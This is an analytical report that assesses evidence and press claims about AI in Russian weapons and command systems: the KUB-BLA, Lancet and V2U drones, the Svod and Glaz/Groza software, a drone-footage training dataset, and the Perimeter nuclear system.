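The KUB-BLA went through testing, use and adoption in an unusual order. Its makers said it had "successfully completed tests" when they unveiled it in Abu Dhabi in February 2019, according to Army Recognition's *IDEX 2019* (2019). But it didn't pass its state tests until November 2021, and DefenseMirror reported in 2022 that serial deliveries to the army were due that year. At the end of August 2022, a Russian government newspaper cited by Bode and Watts was still reporting a recommendation to adopt the drone, more than five months after Kyiv residents began finding it on their streets.

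The wreckage proved that Russia was using the drone, but reporters were more interested in what it could do by itself. WIRED's March story, "Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare", attributed the AI claim to the maker and added that it was unclear whether the drone had operated that way in Ukraine. Other outlets left out that caveat. Neowin's *AI in warfare* said that the drone identified its targets with AI and did not need a human operator. Citing the tabloid Daily Star, it also suggested that one of the drones might have been hunting President Zelensky.

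More careful writers also repeated a claim that went further than the evidence supported. Kallenborn (2022), in *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?*, cited the Dutch peace organisation PAX for the claim that the KUB-BLA, given an uploaded image, could recognise and classify objects in real time. Two weeks later Kahn (2022), in the Fortune article *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots*, wrote that, according to ZALA, an operator could upload a picture of a target before launch and the drone would then find similar targets on its own. This is close to autonomous target selection, but Kahn also writes in the same article that the operator chooses to attack once the enemy has been spotted. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had every reason to sound the alarm but was more restrained, acknowledging in *Autonomous Weapon Systems used in Ukraine*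 that open-source information on the technical details was "unclear".

### What ZALA had actually claimed

The AI claim came from two separate announcements of 2019, and neither of them makes it.

According to the KUB-BLA announcement printed by Army Recognition, the target's coordinates are "specified manually or acquired from payload targeting image". In the clumsier English of Rostec's *Kalashnikov Concern Created KYB-UAV*, the drone flies to coordinates set by hand "or to the image from the guidance target load". Rostec's text does not mention AI, though it calls the drone one of Kalashnikov's "intellectual weapons", which is probably just a poor translation of "smart".

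The awkward phrase "target load" may help explain how the uploaded image got into the story. In ZALA's English it seems to mean the payload, such as a camera. The same sentence about another ZALA product has "main target loads" in one translation and "primary target payloads" in another. If so, the "image" is what the drone's own camera sees. A reader who did not know this could easily take "load" to mean a picture that somebody loads into the drone. This explanation is a guess, but neither 2019 announcement describes an upload.

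The other product was AIVI, short for Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification. UAS Vision carried the launch text for the MAKS air show near Moscow in August 2019, half a year after the KUB-BLA's debut. ZALA's *New Technology Based on Artificial Intelligence AIVI* describes real-time "detection and recognition of objects by class and type" on board a drone. ZALA claims that AIVI covers 60 times more ground per flight, recognises more than 1,000 objects at once and has "no analogues in the world". The suggested uses include finding forest fires, illegal dumps, oil spills and people in dense vegetation. They also include rescue work and aerial reconnaissance, so a military use was possible. But ZALA names no weapon in this text or in *Keeping up with the times*, a second text about AIVI that credits the system's learning to neural networks.

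At some point, published accounts combined the two products. Army Technology's *Zala KYB Strike Drone, Russia* now states as fact that the KUB-BLA has AIVI. Army Recognition also connects them, but says the data go straight to an operator on the ground, which is not how a weapon that picks its own targets would work.

ZALA may have promoted AIVI before the system was in regular use. In April 2026, www1.ru (2026) reported that ZALA's improved Z-16 was the first of the firm's reconnaissance aircraft with a machine-vision system on board. Either "first" is sales talk, or AIVI was not standard equipment more than six years after its launch. Reconnaissance drones are reusable, so it makes sense to put an expensive computer in one. If they did not have the system, the KUB-BLA, which destroys itself on its first successful mission, was unlikely to have it in 2022.

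### Allen's argument

Gregory Allen went back to the same two announcements in *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published on 26 May 2022. Allen directed CSIS's AI governance project.

Allen first examined AIVI and found that its Russian-language press release never mentions the KUB-BLA or any military application. The product is aimed at industry and agriculture. ZALA might still have adapted the software for a weapon, but Allen thought this was much harder than it sounds. A neural network learns to recognise objects from labelled examples, which must resemble the images it will process in use. A developer can get these examples from a commercial customer but not from an enemy army. Satellites are an exception because they photograph foreign forces even in peacetime, but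 their images are not enough to train a drone's targeting computer.

Allen then pointed out that the phrase "payload targeting image" in the KUB-BLA's announcement fits many ordinary weapons whose operators pick a target from a video feed. A Rostec executive had called the KUB-BLA a "domestic analogue" of the Israeli Orbiter 1K, which looks nearly identical and works this way. After the operator has chosen a target, the drone needs only terminal guidance. US Defense Department policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets itself. Heat-seeking missiles such as the Stinger have followed targets on their own for decades without being classed as autonomous weapons.

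Allen also argued that Kalashnikov would surely have told customers if it had put AI targeting into the KUB-BLA. The company was promoting the drone heavily, had bragged about its use in Ukraine and had talked openly in the past about wanting a "fully automated combat module" based on neural networks.

Some of these steps are stronger than others. Anyone can check the reading of the press releases, and it removes the main support for the claim in WIRED. It shows that ZALA had not announced an AI-guided KUB-BLA, though the company may still have built one.

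The comparison with the Orbiter 1K is weaker than Allen suggests. Bode and Watts found early press coverage that described the Orbiter as able to scan an area, detect a target and destroy it independently. They think it may be technically capable of striking without human assessment, though operators do not use it that way.

The strength of the argument from silence depends on the company. Some makers change their story when it suits them. Bode and Watts report that the Turkish firm STM had advertised its Kargu-2 drone as autonomous, then denied that it could attack by itself after a UN report on Libya drew attention to it in 2021. But Kalashnikov advertises AI when it has it to sell, or thinks it does, and it was not being reticent in early 2022. ZALA had claimed in 2021 that a naval version of the KUB-BLA could fly as part of a swarm, and Shephard Media's *Reporting on Russia's invasion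 of Ukraine (podcast)* questioned Kalashnikov's boast that the drone's speed, endurance and payload were unique. What the company did later also supports Allen. *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition 'soon to appear on frontline'* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Alan Lushnikov, told TASS in August 2026 about a new model with an AI-supported homing seeker.

Allen did not cite any examination of the electronics in the Kyiv wreckage, which would have been more direct evidence than press releases. He wrote "probably" and considered an unannounced upgrade possible but doubtful.

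Allen was less reassuring about the future. An unnamed Russian military source had told RIA Novosti that drones would receive a "digital catalog" of NATO equipment in visible light and infrared, so that they could recognise a partly hidden vehicle. Rogozin promised almost the same thing for the Marker robot the following January. Western arms deliveries were now giving Russia the chance to collect the pictures it needed for such a catalogue. Allen also expected both sides to jam more, and autonomy is more useful to a drone that may lose contact with its operator. A weapon does not need modern AI to choose its own targets. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, circles for hours and attacks enemy radars when it detects their emissions.

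Others also thought machine learning in weapons was some way off. Paul Scharre of CNAS told the Christian Science Monitor in spring 2022, for *War ethics*, that drones that could use it effectively to recognise targets were still "5 to 10 years" away.

### CNA's second look

In September 2022 CNA's Russia team published *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a review of the 18 months or so since its survey of the same main title. The review is much less substantial than the survey, with only a few pages of reflections and no sources for most of its statements. The analysts wrote that their open-source collection "has not identified the use of AI and/or ML" (machine learning) in Russian military activity in Ukraine. They admitted that such use was hard to find because AI lacks the usual visual indicators.

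This is a serious limit because a KUB-BLA with a neural network would look exactly like one without, whereas a new missile usually has a new shape that somebody will photograph. CNA's finding is therefore equally consistent with Russia using no AI weapons in the war and with it using a few that nobody had taken apart or boasted about. The finding does make widespread and effective use unlikely, since by then people on both sides had filmed and examined a great deal of Russian equipment.

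The Ukrainian outlet Frontliner later came to a similar view of 2022. According to its article *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, people operated the drones and AI was nearly absent from the front. The first known Russian use of AI in the war was a poorly made deepfake video.

CNA's analysts could observe drones well enough, and they mostly saw shortages. Russian reconnaissance drones found targets for the artillery with some success, but Ukrainian defences destroyed many of them. Russia lacked long-range combat drones and seemed to be turning to Iran for them. Soldiers were using DJI Mavics, which are commercial Chinese quadcopters, and volunteers were delivering them and training the operators. Sanctions had cut off foreign parts, IT specialists were leaving and most research partnerships had collapsed. The analysts called the outlook for AI and autonomy in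 Russia "bleak".

### The Lancet

The maker did claim autonomy for the Lancet. UAS Vision's *New Loitering Munition from ZALA AERO* (2019) carried Kalashnikov's June 2019 announcement, in which the company called the drone "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target" and said it had finished testing. Kalashnikov also said the drone had a range of 40 kilometres, could reach a target by coordinates, camera or both, and could send back video. Allen noted in May 2022 that Russia had used the Lancet in Syria under remote control and that nobody had yet confirmed its use in Ukraine. He thought this was the weapon Russia would be tempted to use autonomously, if it performed as advertised.

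The Lancet, made by ZALA, soon became common in Ukraine and was very effective. It was harder to tell whether it found its own targets, and ZALA did not clarify this. On 16 July 2023, the state channel Russia-1 broadcast a report that included interviews with Alexander Zakharov, ZALA's chief designer. MEMRI's *Russian TV Report About 'Lancet' Kamikaze Drones* (2023) summarises the report's claims that production had risen as much as fifty times since the start of the war and that the next generation would attack in swarms and prioritise valuable targets. According to www1.ru's *New generation of Russian Lancet drones will be virtually invulnerable, developers say* (2023), Zakharov said that the operator would set the area and the drone would choose the target.

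But in a television interview that same month, Israel Noticias reports, Zakharov also rejected the label of AI and said that the Lancet ran on specific algorithms and decision-making processes. Both statements could be true, because the Harpy picks its targets by fixed rules and a Lancet might too. Zakharov was also promising that a future Lancet would choose for itself, while describing the current one as following algorithms.

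A May 2023 entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Russian AI-Enabled Lancet Drone Causes Destruction in Ukraine Conflict* (2023), had already gone further than the designer by recording the Lancet's "AI-driven autonomous targeting" as fact. An AI wrote the summary, according to a label on the page. Anyone using that database to count autonomous attacks would be relying on claims from ZALA's advertising.

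#### What was inside

Better evidence came in March 2023, when Ukrainian authorities displayed a shot-down Lancet that contained chips from the American firms Nvidia and Xilinx, as the Kyiv Independent reported. The Nvidia part was a Jetson TX2, a small computer for running AI on low-power devices. In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso reviewed the public images for the Institute for Science and International Security and also found a Swiss satellite-navigation module that resists jamming and a Czech motor popular with model-aircraft hobbyists, its logo taped over in some pictures. The only Russian component he could identify was the battery.

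The Jetson shows that ZALA wanted to process images on board, since a drone that only flew to coordinates and sent back video would hardly need one. It does not show what program ran on it. Faragasso's key findings say the module lets the drone "autonomously seek and track specific objects". Later he writes more modestly that Russian designers can program such modules to help spot potential targets, pass the information to an operator and make the strike more accurate, which would still leave the choice of target to a person. He cites a Forbes article for the statement that Lancets can attack autonomously in groups. That article is dated two days after the Russia-1 broadcast, so at least this part of the report may well come from ZALA.

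He also mentions contrary evidence from Ukrainian officials, who observed that Lancets tended to strike while Russian reconnaissance drones were overhead. This suggests that in early 2023 people were usually finding the target with one drone and then sending another to hit it.

#### What the videos show

In October 2023 Russian channels published footage of Lancets hitting two Czech-made weapons, an RM-70 rocket launcher near Toretsk and a DANA self-propelled gun. EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia's Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* stated that the drone had identified and struck both without human intervention. The visible evidence for this was a thin, faint green box around the sight in the DANA video. A few months later, SOFX's *Russia's Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024) described a more interesting change in the Lancet's display,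 which had begun to show the names of vehicles where it used to show only "target lock".

A box around a target in drone footage is weak evidence of AI, since older image-processing software can also track part of an image and frame it. A label naming the vehicle suggests that the software is classifying objects, which is probably a real advance. But neither the box nor the label shows whether an operator had already picked the target. Released videos also don't show how often the software makes mistakes, though the Lancet that hit a pile of debris shows that it sometimes does.

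By 2025 there was good evidence of terminal guidance, but the evidence that the Lancet could find targets on its own was still weak. The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that both armies had focused since at least mid-2023 on machine vision, which can keep a drone locked on a moving target. Frontliner found no real confirmation of the 2023 claims about AI in the Lancet outside promotional material. Even HUR, which has no reason to play down the danger, has spoken only of Russia testing AI on Lancets with Nvidia technology, according to Euromaidan Press' *GUR* (another abbreviation for HUR).

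ZALA's claims have since become more specific. In May 2026 it released footage of Lancets with an AI guidance and recognition system called IRRA. www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment, including the Swedish-British BvS 10 "Viking"* (2026) lists 13 destroyed targets, among them a tank, two radars and a minivan, but no misses. The advertised benefit is accuracy under jamming, which terminal guidance alone would provide. In *Onboard AI for the Fuel and Energy Complex*, ZALA also uses the name IRRA for a system that inspects energy facilities. The shared name could easily cause the same confusion as AIVI, although this time ZALA itself has used the name for a weapon.

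Lancet debris has also been found in central Kyiv. TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv* reports that the Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman said on television that such drones find targets by comparing live images with stored ones and need no control signal. If that is right, this would be the clearest case yet of a Lancet selecting its own target. But Hetman was describing how this type of drone works, and an account of the software in the Kyiv wreck would be far more convincing.

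### How well the survey predicted the war

CNA's 2021 survey expected no breakout in Russian AI, and none was visible in 2022. The weaknesses it listed, above all the loss of specialists and dependence on the state, got worse after the invasion. The survey was wrong about foreign partners. It expected Russia's growing ties with technologically mature countries to bring some benefit, and singled out agreements with Huawei and Samsung. By September 2022, Samsung had pulled out and Huawei had partly withdrawn. It would be unfair to blame the survey for this, since Edmonds and colleagues were not forecasting an invasion or the sanctions that came with it.

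Mapping institutions did not predict well what would matter at the front. The quadcopters that volunteers delivered came from a Chinese consumer brand, not from the state research system that CNA had spent a year mapping. Before the war, Russian officers had emphasised using AI to analyse data and help with decisions, but the 2022 review found no trace of these uses in Ukraine.

The review's "bleak" outlook has held up less well than the survey. The review predicted that sanctions would do lasting damage to Russia's ability to develop and field such weapons, but six months later the Ukrainians displayed a Lancet containing an American AI computer. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency has since dated Russia's limited use of AI in drones to 2023, which also makes Scharre's estimate of five to ten years look too long. A search for announcements would also have missed the V2U, a later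 drone that is known from its wreckage and that Russian officials have hardly mentioned. The best early forecast, which Bendett and his co-authors made in 2021 and Allen repeated in 2022, was that if a war went on long enough, it would give Russia the pictures of Western equipment that its programmers had lacked.

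## AI in Russian military command systems

Outsiders learn about Russian command software mostly from the people who order, write or use it. The software runs on laptops in bunkers and tablets in trenches, and is harder for outsiders to examine than a crashed drone, whose parts they can photograph and take apart.

An automated command system is the software and communications that link sensors, commanders and weapons. Russian military writers have long wanted a single system for the whole force, from small units up to the national leadership. Kateryna Bondar's March 2026 CSIS study, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, lists the work it should take over: continuously collecting data and displaying it on operators' screens; receiving and passing on orders, alerts and targeting instructions; and keeping records as events unfold. The purpose is to shorten the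 time between finding a target and hitting it.

Russian plans would add AI to command systems as an "intelligent component". It would forecast how a battle might go, including the pace of an advance and the probable losses, and propose options to a commander, who would still decide. But much of a command system needs no AI, such as a program that only sends a target's coordinates from a drone crew to a gun crew.

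The Ministry of Defence began by writing standards in the early 2000s, and in 2013 it adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, for its command systems. Bondar finds that the ministry has had limited success in turning this groundwork into a system that works on a large scale, and she blames organisation more than technology. The state institutes that do the work are good at missiles and other hardware, but they still rely heavily on paper questionnaires to learn what users need from software.

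### The Unified Tactical-Level Control System

Russian authorities once presented the Unified Tactical-Level Control System as their breakthrough in digital command. It was meant to use secure radios, vehicle computers and data links to give every unit the same picture of the battlefield in real time. According to Bondar, the army reportedly used the system in the Kavkaz 2016 exercise, and it had reached production by 2018. Field reports then described unreliable data links, patchy integration between units and little resistance to jamming.

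An exercise is an easy test for a network because the organisers control the timing and strength of the jamming. Bondar does not say how many units the field reports covered, so it is unclear whether the system failed everywhere or only in some places. Russian troops in Ukraine navigated and marked targets with AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. This suggests that the problem was widespread, since they would have had little need for either if the official system had worked.

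Both substitutes, AlpineQuest and Discord, caused problems. In early 2025, a doctored copy of AlpineQuest circulated with spyware that sent out users' locations, contacts and files. Russia banned Discord in 2024, apparently without a comparable replacement for the drone crews who depended on it, and many of them kept using it through VPNs.

### Svod

Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced the next attempt, Svod, in August 2025, with similar promises. According to www1.ru (2025), Svod would connect everyone from platoon level up in one protected network, with maps, weather reports, satellite images and live information on the air and ground situation. Bondar could not tell whether Svod was new or a reworking of earlier projects.

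"Svod" is an ordinary Russian word that can mean a compilation, but foreign and Russian commentators have treated the name as an abbreviation. NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, from a NATO-accredited centre that studies command and control, says it stands for the Russian for "military data exchange system". A Russian analyst quoted in Sputnik's *Russian Military's AI Integration Work Is Tit-for-Tat Response to NATO's Experiments* (2026) says it stands for "Automated Troop Command-and-Control System", but the initials of that phrase in Russian do not spell SVOD. The NATO paper also includes a photograph of Glaz/Groza, a different program. These writers were probably not working from technical documents.

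The timetable slipped, although officials never announced a delay. According to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Belousov originally planned a combat trial from September to November 2025, before Svod was extended to all the groupings, the large commands into which Russia divides its forces in Ukraine. In December he declared the trial in the "Center" grouping a success and set a new deadline of September 2026. 112.ua reported that testing was over and that battalions of two armies would get the system first, from April. Yet in July 2026 the Center grouping's commander, Major General Konstantin Nechaev, was still describing trial use, then in its tenth month.

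According to the television station Channel Five, Nechaev told Belousov that "everyone" in the units with Svod spoke of it "only positively". Soldiers usually have some complaints about software, so this is better evidence of how generals report to ministers than of how well Svod works. More usefully, the state broadcaster's site Vesti reports that Belousov ordered changes so that the system would assess drone crews' actions more accurately, which suggests that someone had noticed a fault.

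Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister for digital matters, gave the fullest account so far in an interview published by Kommersant on 24 November 2026, *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»* ("AI has already become a factor in military superiority"). He said that in September troops in all six groupings had used Svod's services "to one extent or another", and that the ministry had therefore carried out the minister's order. His statement would be true even if only one battalion in each grouping had used the services. He also said that the ministry still had to add users, extend Svod to more levels of command and train instructors.

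Shcherbinin insisted that Svod is not an automated command system. The ministry's channel Zvezda reported from the same interview that Svod's main job for now is to collect information from sensors and show it on a map. The commander chooses the weapon. Shcherbinin named the right measure of success, the time from detection to strike, but Zvezda's report has no figure for it.

Russian media changed his claim within hours. RIA Novosti understated it, reporting that troops had "tested" Svod in all six groupings, while Vesti overstated it, reporting that Svod was now working in all of them. His remarks on AI also changed in the coverage. Kommersant reported that the ministry was introducing software that merges data from sensors, satellites and open sources, identifies objects and recommends targets and weapons, and that some of it was in combat trials. He compared it to the products of the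 American firms Palantir and Anduril. RIA Novosti described it in a headline as AI "for making decisions in battle".

Svod itself had been labelled as AI much earlier, including in the title of UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called "Svod"*, a Ukrainian article based on a January 2026 Forbes analysis. Rossiyskaya Gazeta also wrote that the platform actively uses AI. Some of its services may do so, but collecting reports and putting them on a map does not require AI.

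A day after the interview, the commentator Alexei Ramm said on Zvezda that Svod was helping Russian troops push through Ukrainian defences. He did not compare units with and without it. RUSI found in a study of Russian precision strikes that Russia has moved from massed fire to massed precision but struggles to turn this into decisive breakthroughs. Even the better precision may not come from Svod, since Russia has improved its drones and other software at the same time.

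Bondar suggests watching for shorter decision cycles, closer links between sensors and guns, and coordination that survives jamming. Ukrainian units could notice all of these in combat, without relying on a Russian minister's claims. Russia's defence ministry says Svod has had a long field trial and is now reaching some users in every grouping. It has not published the number of users or the time they save.

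### How Glaz/Groza turns video into firing data

Glaz/Groza ("Eye/Thunderstorm") spread with much less publicity. Its developer is unknown. Bondar dates the software to 2023 and the first versions in combat units to early 2024, and Militarnyi's *Russian Army Implements Glaz/Groza Command and Control System* also dates the first sporadic use to early 2024. By Bondar's account, drone and artillery units were using it routinely in August 2025, but www1.ru (2025) still presented it that month as newly developed.

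It replaced a slow procedure. An observer would judge distances by eye from landmarks and read the data over the radio to an artillery officer, while the gun crew waited. With Glaz/Groza, the work goes like this:

1. A drone operator with Glaz on the remote controller sees a target, puts the crosshair on it and clicks once.
2. Glaz works out the target's coordinates from the drone's telemetry, the data it sends about its own flight, and passes them to a colleague with Groza on a tablet or laptop.
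3. Groza shows the target on a map and calculates the range, the direction and the angle of the barrel, using stored firing tables for Russian guns and mortars.
4. An officer sends these figures to the crew, which fires.
5. The operator moves the crosshair to the place where the shell landed, and Groza calculates a correction.

Bondar does not give the formula for the second step, but the basic geometry is simple on flat ground. If the drone is at height *h* and its camera points down at an angle *θ* below the horizontal, the target is *h* / tan *θ* away horizontally. For a drone at 300 metres and an angle of 30 degrees, that is about 520 metres. A one-degree error in the angle changes the result by about 20 metres, enough to miss a dugout. The correction in the last step removes most of this error because it affects the target and the point of impact in nearly the same way.

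None of this needs machine learning. A person finds the target, and the rest is trigonometry and table lookup. Glaz/Groza is probably the best-documented improvement in Russian command software during the war, and it may contain no AI. Bondar writes that it cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes, but she gives no timings from fire missions, and "hours" may describe the old method when it was unusually slow.

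The developers later added tools for planning drone flights and reserving radio frequencies. The tools address a common problem in which Russian units compete for the same frequencies and jam their own side's drones. A companion program, ZOV Maps, is an alternative to AlpineQuest.

Cadets now learn Glaz/Groza at the Mikhailovskaya artillery academy in St Petersburg, and the "Arkhangel" drone school includes it in a ten-day programme. Instructors therefore spend time on the software, but this does not prove that every battery has it. In *Russia developing new Glaz/Groza system for combat coordination*, Babaiev relays an Institute for the Study of War assessment that the ministry was backing Glaz/Groza while soldiers at the front still used other systems. CEPA, another Washington think tank, describes a wider trend in which command centres combine drone video, observers' reports and intercepted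 signals, and Android-based software for following the battle is widely used.

### Bondar's three kinds of source

Most public information about Glaz/Groza comes from Bondar's study, which also shows how to learn more than official announcements reveal without secret information. She read military journals, followed more than 150 Telegram channels and closed or semi-closed groups, and collected official statements and state media reports.

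| Source | What Bondar learned from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Military journals | How ready officers think AI is, how far Russia lags behind Ukraine, what an automated command system should do | The authors may be arguing for research money |
| Telegram channels and groups of engineers, volunteers and developers | Which programs troops use, how these change and what goes wrong with them | Developers promote their own work, and nobody counts the users |
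| Official statements and state media | Svod's timetable, the drone-strike database, the leadership's priorities | Officials choose what to show |

The ministry's statements, the military journals and the Telegram groups are more convincing together than any one of them is alone. A reader who relied only on the ministry would conclude that a modern command network was about to arrive. But writers in the journals complained in early 2025 that the forces still had no fully functional system for managing drones, and members of the Telegram groups were busy with tools that civilians had written. Bondar concludes that Russia has shifted priority from a single comprehensive system to small programs for particular jobs. Eight months later, Shcherbinin described Svod as a set of services and not a command system, which fits this conclusion well.

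She is less sceptical about some official numbers. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's unmanned forces, said in an interview that drones carry out up to 80 per cent of fire missions. The figure appears as fact in the study's summary, although his branch benefits from it.

#### The readiness ratings

The study's most quoted figures are technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (system proven in use). Russian assessments put AI for images and sound at TRL 6–9 and AI for text at TRL 1–3.

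The first rating covers everything from devices that have had one good demonstration to weapons in daily use, because Level 6 usually means a prototype that has worked in realistic conditions. The rating fits the evidence that the Lancet can track a target, but does not show how many weapons have such software or how often the software errs.

The low rating for text matters because, according to research Bondar cites, commanders planning and carrying out operations spend more than 55 per cent of their time drafting, presenting and approving documents. She attributes the lack of progress to the difficulty of building networks that can interpret Russian military texts and to the absence of certified tools that the forces may use securely. The second reason is more persuasive, since commercial language models could already handle Russian well. The rating probably reflects restrictions on the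 tools the army could use more than the limits of the technology.

It may now be out of date. Kommersant reported in November 2026, again from the Shcherbinin interview, that the ministry had set up a reference system based on a large language model in the confidential part of its network, and a platform on which several AI agents work with restricted documents. Bondar had predicted something similar, and expected the military to borrow from civilian models, including foreign open-weight ones. But Shcherbinin also described "military-technical experiments", which let the ministry try AI tools that its rules do not yet permit, with few users and on a separate part of the network. The language model may be in general use or in one of these experiments.

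#### The lag behind Ukraine

In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were roughly one and a half to two years behind Ukraine, which had already fielded Delta, a system that shows the battlefield on a shared map and includes tools for controlling drones. Like Anisimov's paper on the Uran-9, this estimate is an admission against the army's interest, but it also helps justify more work by scholars like them.

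Taken literally, the estimate meant that Russia would reach Ukraine's early-2025 position between mid-2026 and early 2027. Svod appeared in all six groupings in September 2026, which is within that window. It is unclear whether Svod does what Delta did in 2025, and Ukraine has had the same time to improve.

### The drone-video database

In late August 2025 the ministry released a video of Belousov visiting the "Center" grouping's command post. Staff said they had built the drone-strike database he had ordered. They also demonstrated software that gathers and analyses crews' reports. Each pilot's footage is tagged with his personal number, so instructors can see whether he is getting better or worse. According to Bondar, all the stored material also goes into datasets for training AI.

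Bondar thinks the video is most likely part of Russian propaganda, but still useful. A staged video can show that a program with a certain interface exists, what it records and what the minister wants to see. Viewers can't tell from it whether the data on the screen are real, how many units submit reports or whether anyone has trained a useful model on the data. Staff who know the minister is coming will also have chosen examples that work.

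The personal numbers show who flew the drone, but not whether the target was a decoy or a wreck left by someone else's earlier strike, so she goes too far when she writes that they remove any chance to falsify results. Belousov's July 2026 order to assess drone crews more accurately suggests that the problem persisted.

In October 2026 the ministry extended the project by letting developers train AI models on its combat footage, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*, which relies on the ministry's own announcement. The footage comes from multicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and FPV drones (flown using the view from an onboard camera). According to Shcherbinin, more than 40 organisations are connected. The ministry has also written a standard classifier so that everyone labels objects the same way. Developers upload their results, and the service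 checks them for completeness and format.

This is the material that Allen thought Russian programmers lacked in 2022. A service like this would be more useful than another secret stock of video, because firms would not each have to collect and label their own. But checking the data for completeness and format does not catch a lorry mislabelled as a tank. The footage is also skewed if crews mostly save their successes, and an FPV drone's camera stops on impact, so it does not show the damage.

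The ministry says that the trained networks will go into drones in the future, so the connected organisations are not evidence of finished weapons. Militarnyi also reports that a draft UN text on autonomous weapons required humans to verify targets identified by AI, and that Russia and the United States removed this requirement. If so, Russian diplomats want more freedom in this area than Russian military writers say they need, since those writers insist that commanders decide.

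### Nuclear command

Outsiders can at least compare the ministry's account of tactical software with those of soldiers, volunteers and Ukrainians. They have no such accounts of nuclear command, and Russia hopes never to use Perimeter, the system people mention most often.

Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", is a Soviet system for retaliating even if a first strike has killed the leadership. It went on duty in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it was supposed to work. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, radiation and shock waves in the ground, while the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, the power to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire command rockets,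 which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the nuclear missiles.

Hoffman writes that the designers considered a version without the officers, but that the Soviet Union did not build it. The system he describes follows fixed rules and leaves the last step to people. It is automation, not AI, by Nadibaidze's definitions.

Russian officers have confirmed little more about Perimeter than its existence. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, said in 2011 that it was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it still worked and had been improved, which could mean new radios, sensors or software. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, reminded Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand", as Perimeter is also known, during a quarrel on social media, but that threat works equally well whether the system uses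 a neural network or electronics from 1985.

Under Russia's published policy on nuclear deterrence, most recently revised in November 2024, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This does not show that people also do all the work leading up to the decision. Russia did not join the 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision on nuclear use, including the supply of information for it.

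The claim that AI is coming to the nuclear forces is mostly inference. Bendett judged in 2024 that the Russian military probably wanted AI in nuclear command. The state armaments programme for 2027–2036 reportedly includes AI for the nuclear forces, but the programme is secret, so outsiders can't check the wording. Officials can name both AI and nuclear weapons as priorities without planning to combine them. Even if the reports are accurate, they don't establish what the AI would be used for. It could include armed robots to guard missile bases, which the Strategic Missile Forces announced as early as 2014, or software that schedules repairs or detects intruders at silos, and none of these would give a machine a role in launch decisions.

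Early warning is a more plausible and more worrying use. It requires sorting radar and satellite signals quickly, and Russian specialists rate signal processing as mature. But that rating is based on uses with plentiful data and combat trials, and there has never been a nuclear missile attack on Russia to provide training data. Developers would have to train a network on simulations and test launches, and could not be sure that it would detect a real attack or avoid false alarms.

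Outsiders cannot find out whether such software already filters the warnings that reach the president, whether anyone has added machine learning to Perimeter, or how often either system errs. Even a serious failure might not become public for years. In September 1983, Soviet warning satellites falsely reported an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

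## The V2U and Molniya drones, known from their wreckage

The V2U, a small propeller-driven attack drone, became known because Ukrainians took it apart and published what they found. Russian officials hardly mentioned it, though they had praised the Uran-9 long before outsiders could check how it performed.

Russia seems to have shown the V2U in public before the drone's first known use in combat. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, from June 2025, includes a photograph of cadets from the Kazan Higher Tank Command School with what appear to be V2Us at a Tanker Day exhibition on 8 September 2024. The photo credit includes a local news agency. HUR says it first spotted the drone at this event, though it may have recognised it only later, when going back through old pictures. The first known combat use was in February 2025, in the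 Sumy region of north-eastern Ukraine. When HUR published its description on 9 June 2025, it was still unclear which company had developed the drone.

Serhii Beskrestnov, the electronic-warfare specialist, had already been posting about V2Us on Telegram for several weeks and had inspected some of the wrecks. Most of what is publicly known about the drone comes from him or from HUR.

Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, lists the parts HUR found in its teardown: a Chinese engine, satellite-navigation module, solid-state drive and rangefinder, a Japanese Sony image sensor, and a Jetson Orin, a later model of the Nvidia computer found in the Lancet. The drone also had a modem with a Russian label, Chinese parts and a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. The warhead weighs about three kilograms. Beskrestnov has put the drone's range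 at 40–60 kilometres and, elsewhere, at 80, with at least 100 for a version with a petrol engine.

Even the findings of a teardown can get garbled. HUR called the board that holds the Nvidia module a Leetop A203, while Long War Journal called it an A603. The discrepancy doesn't change what the drone can do, but it would matter to a sanctions investigator trying to trace who bought the board.

### How the V2U finds its way

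The V2U can navigate by satellite and by inertial sensors, which estimate the drone's position from its movements. Jamming can block the satellite signal, and the inertial estimates drift further the longer the drone flies. HUR thinks the V2U corrects this drift with machine vision, by comparing live camera pictures with terrain images loaded before the flight.

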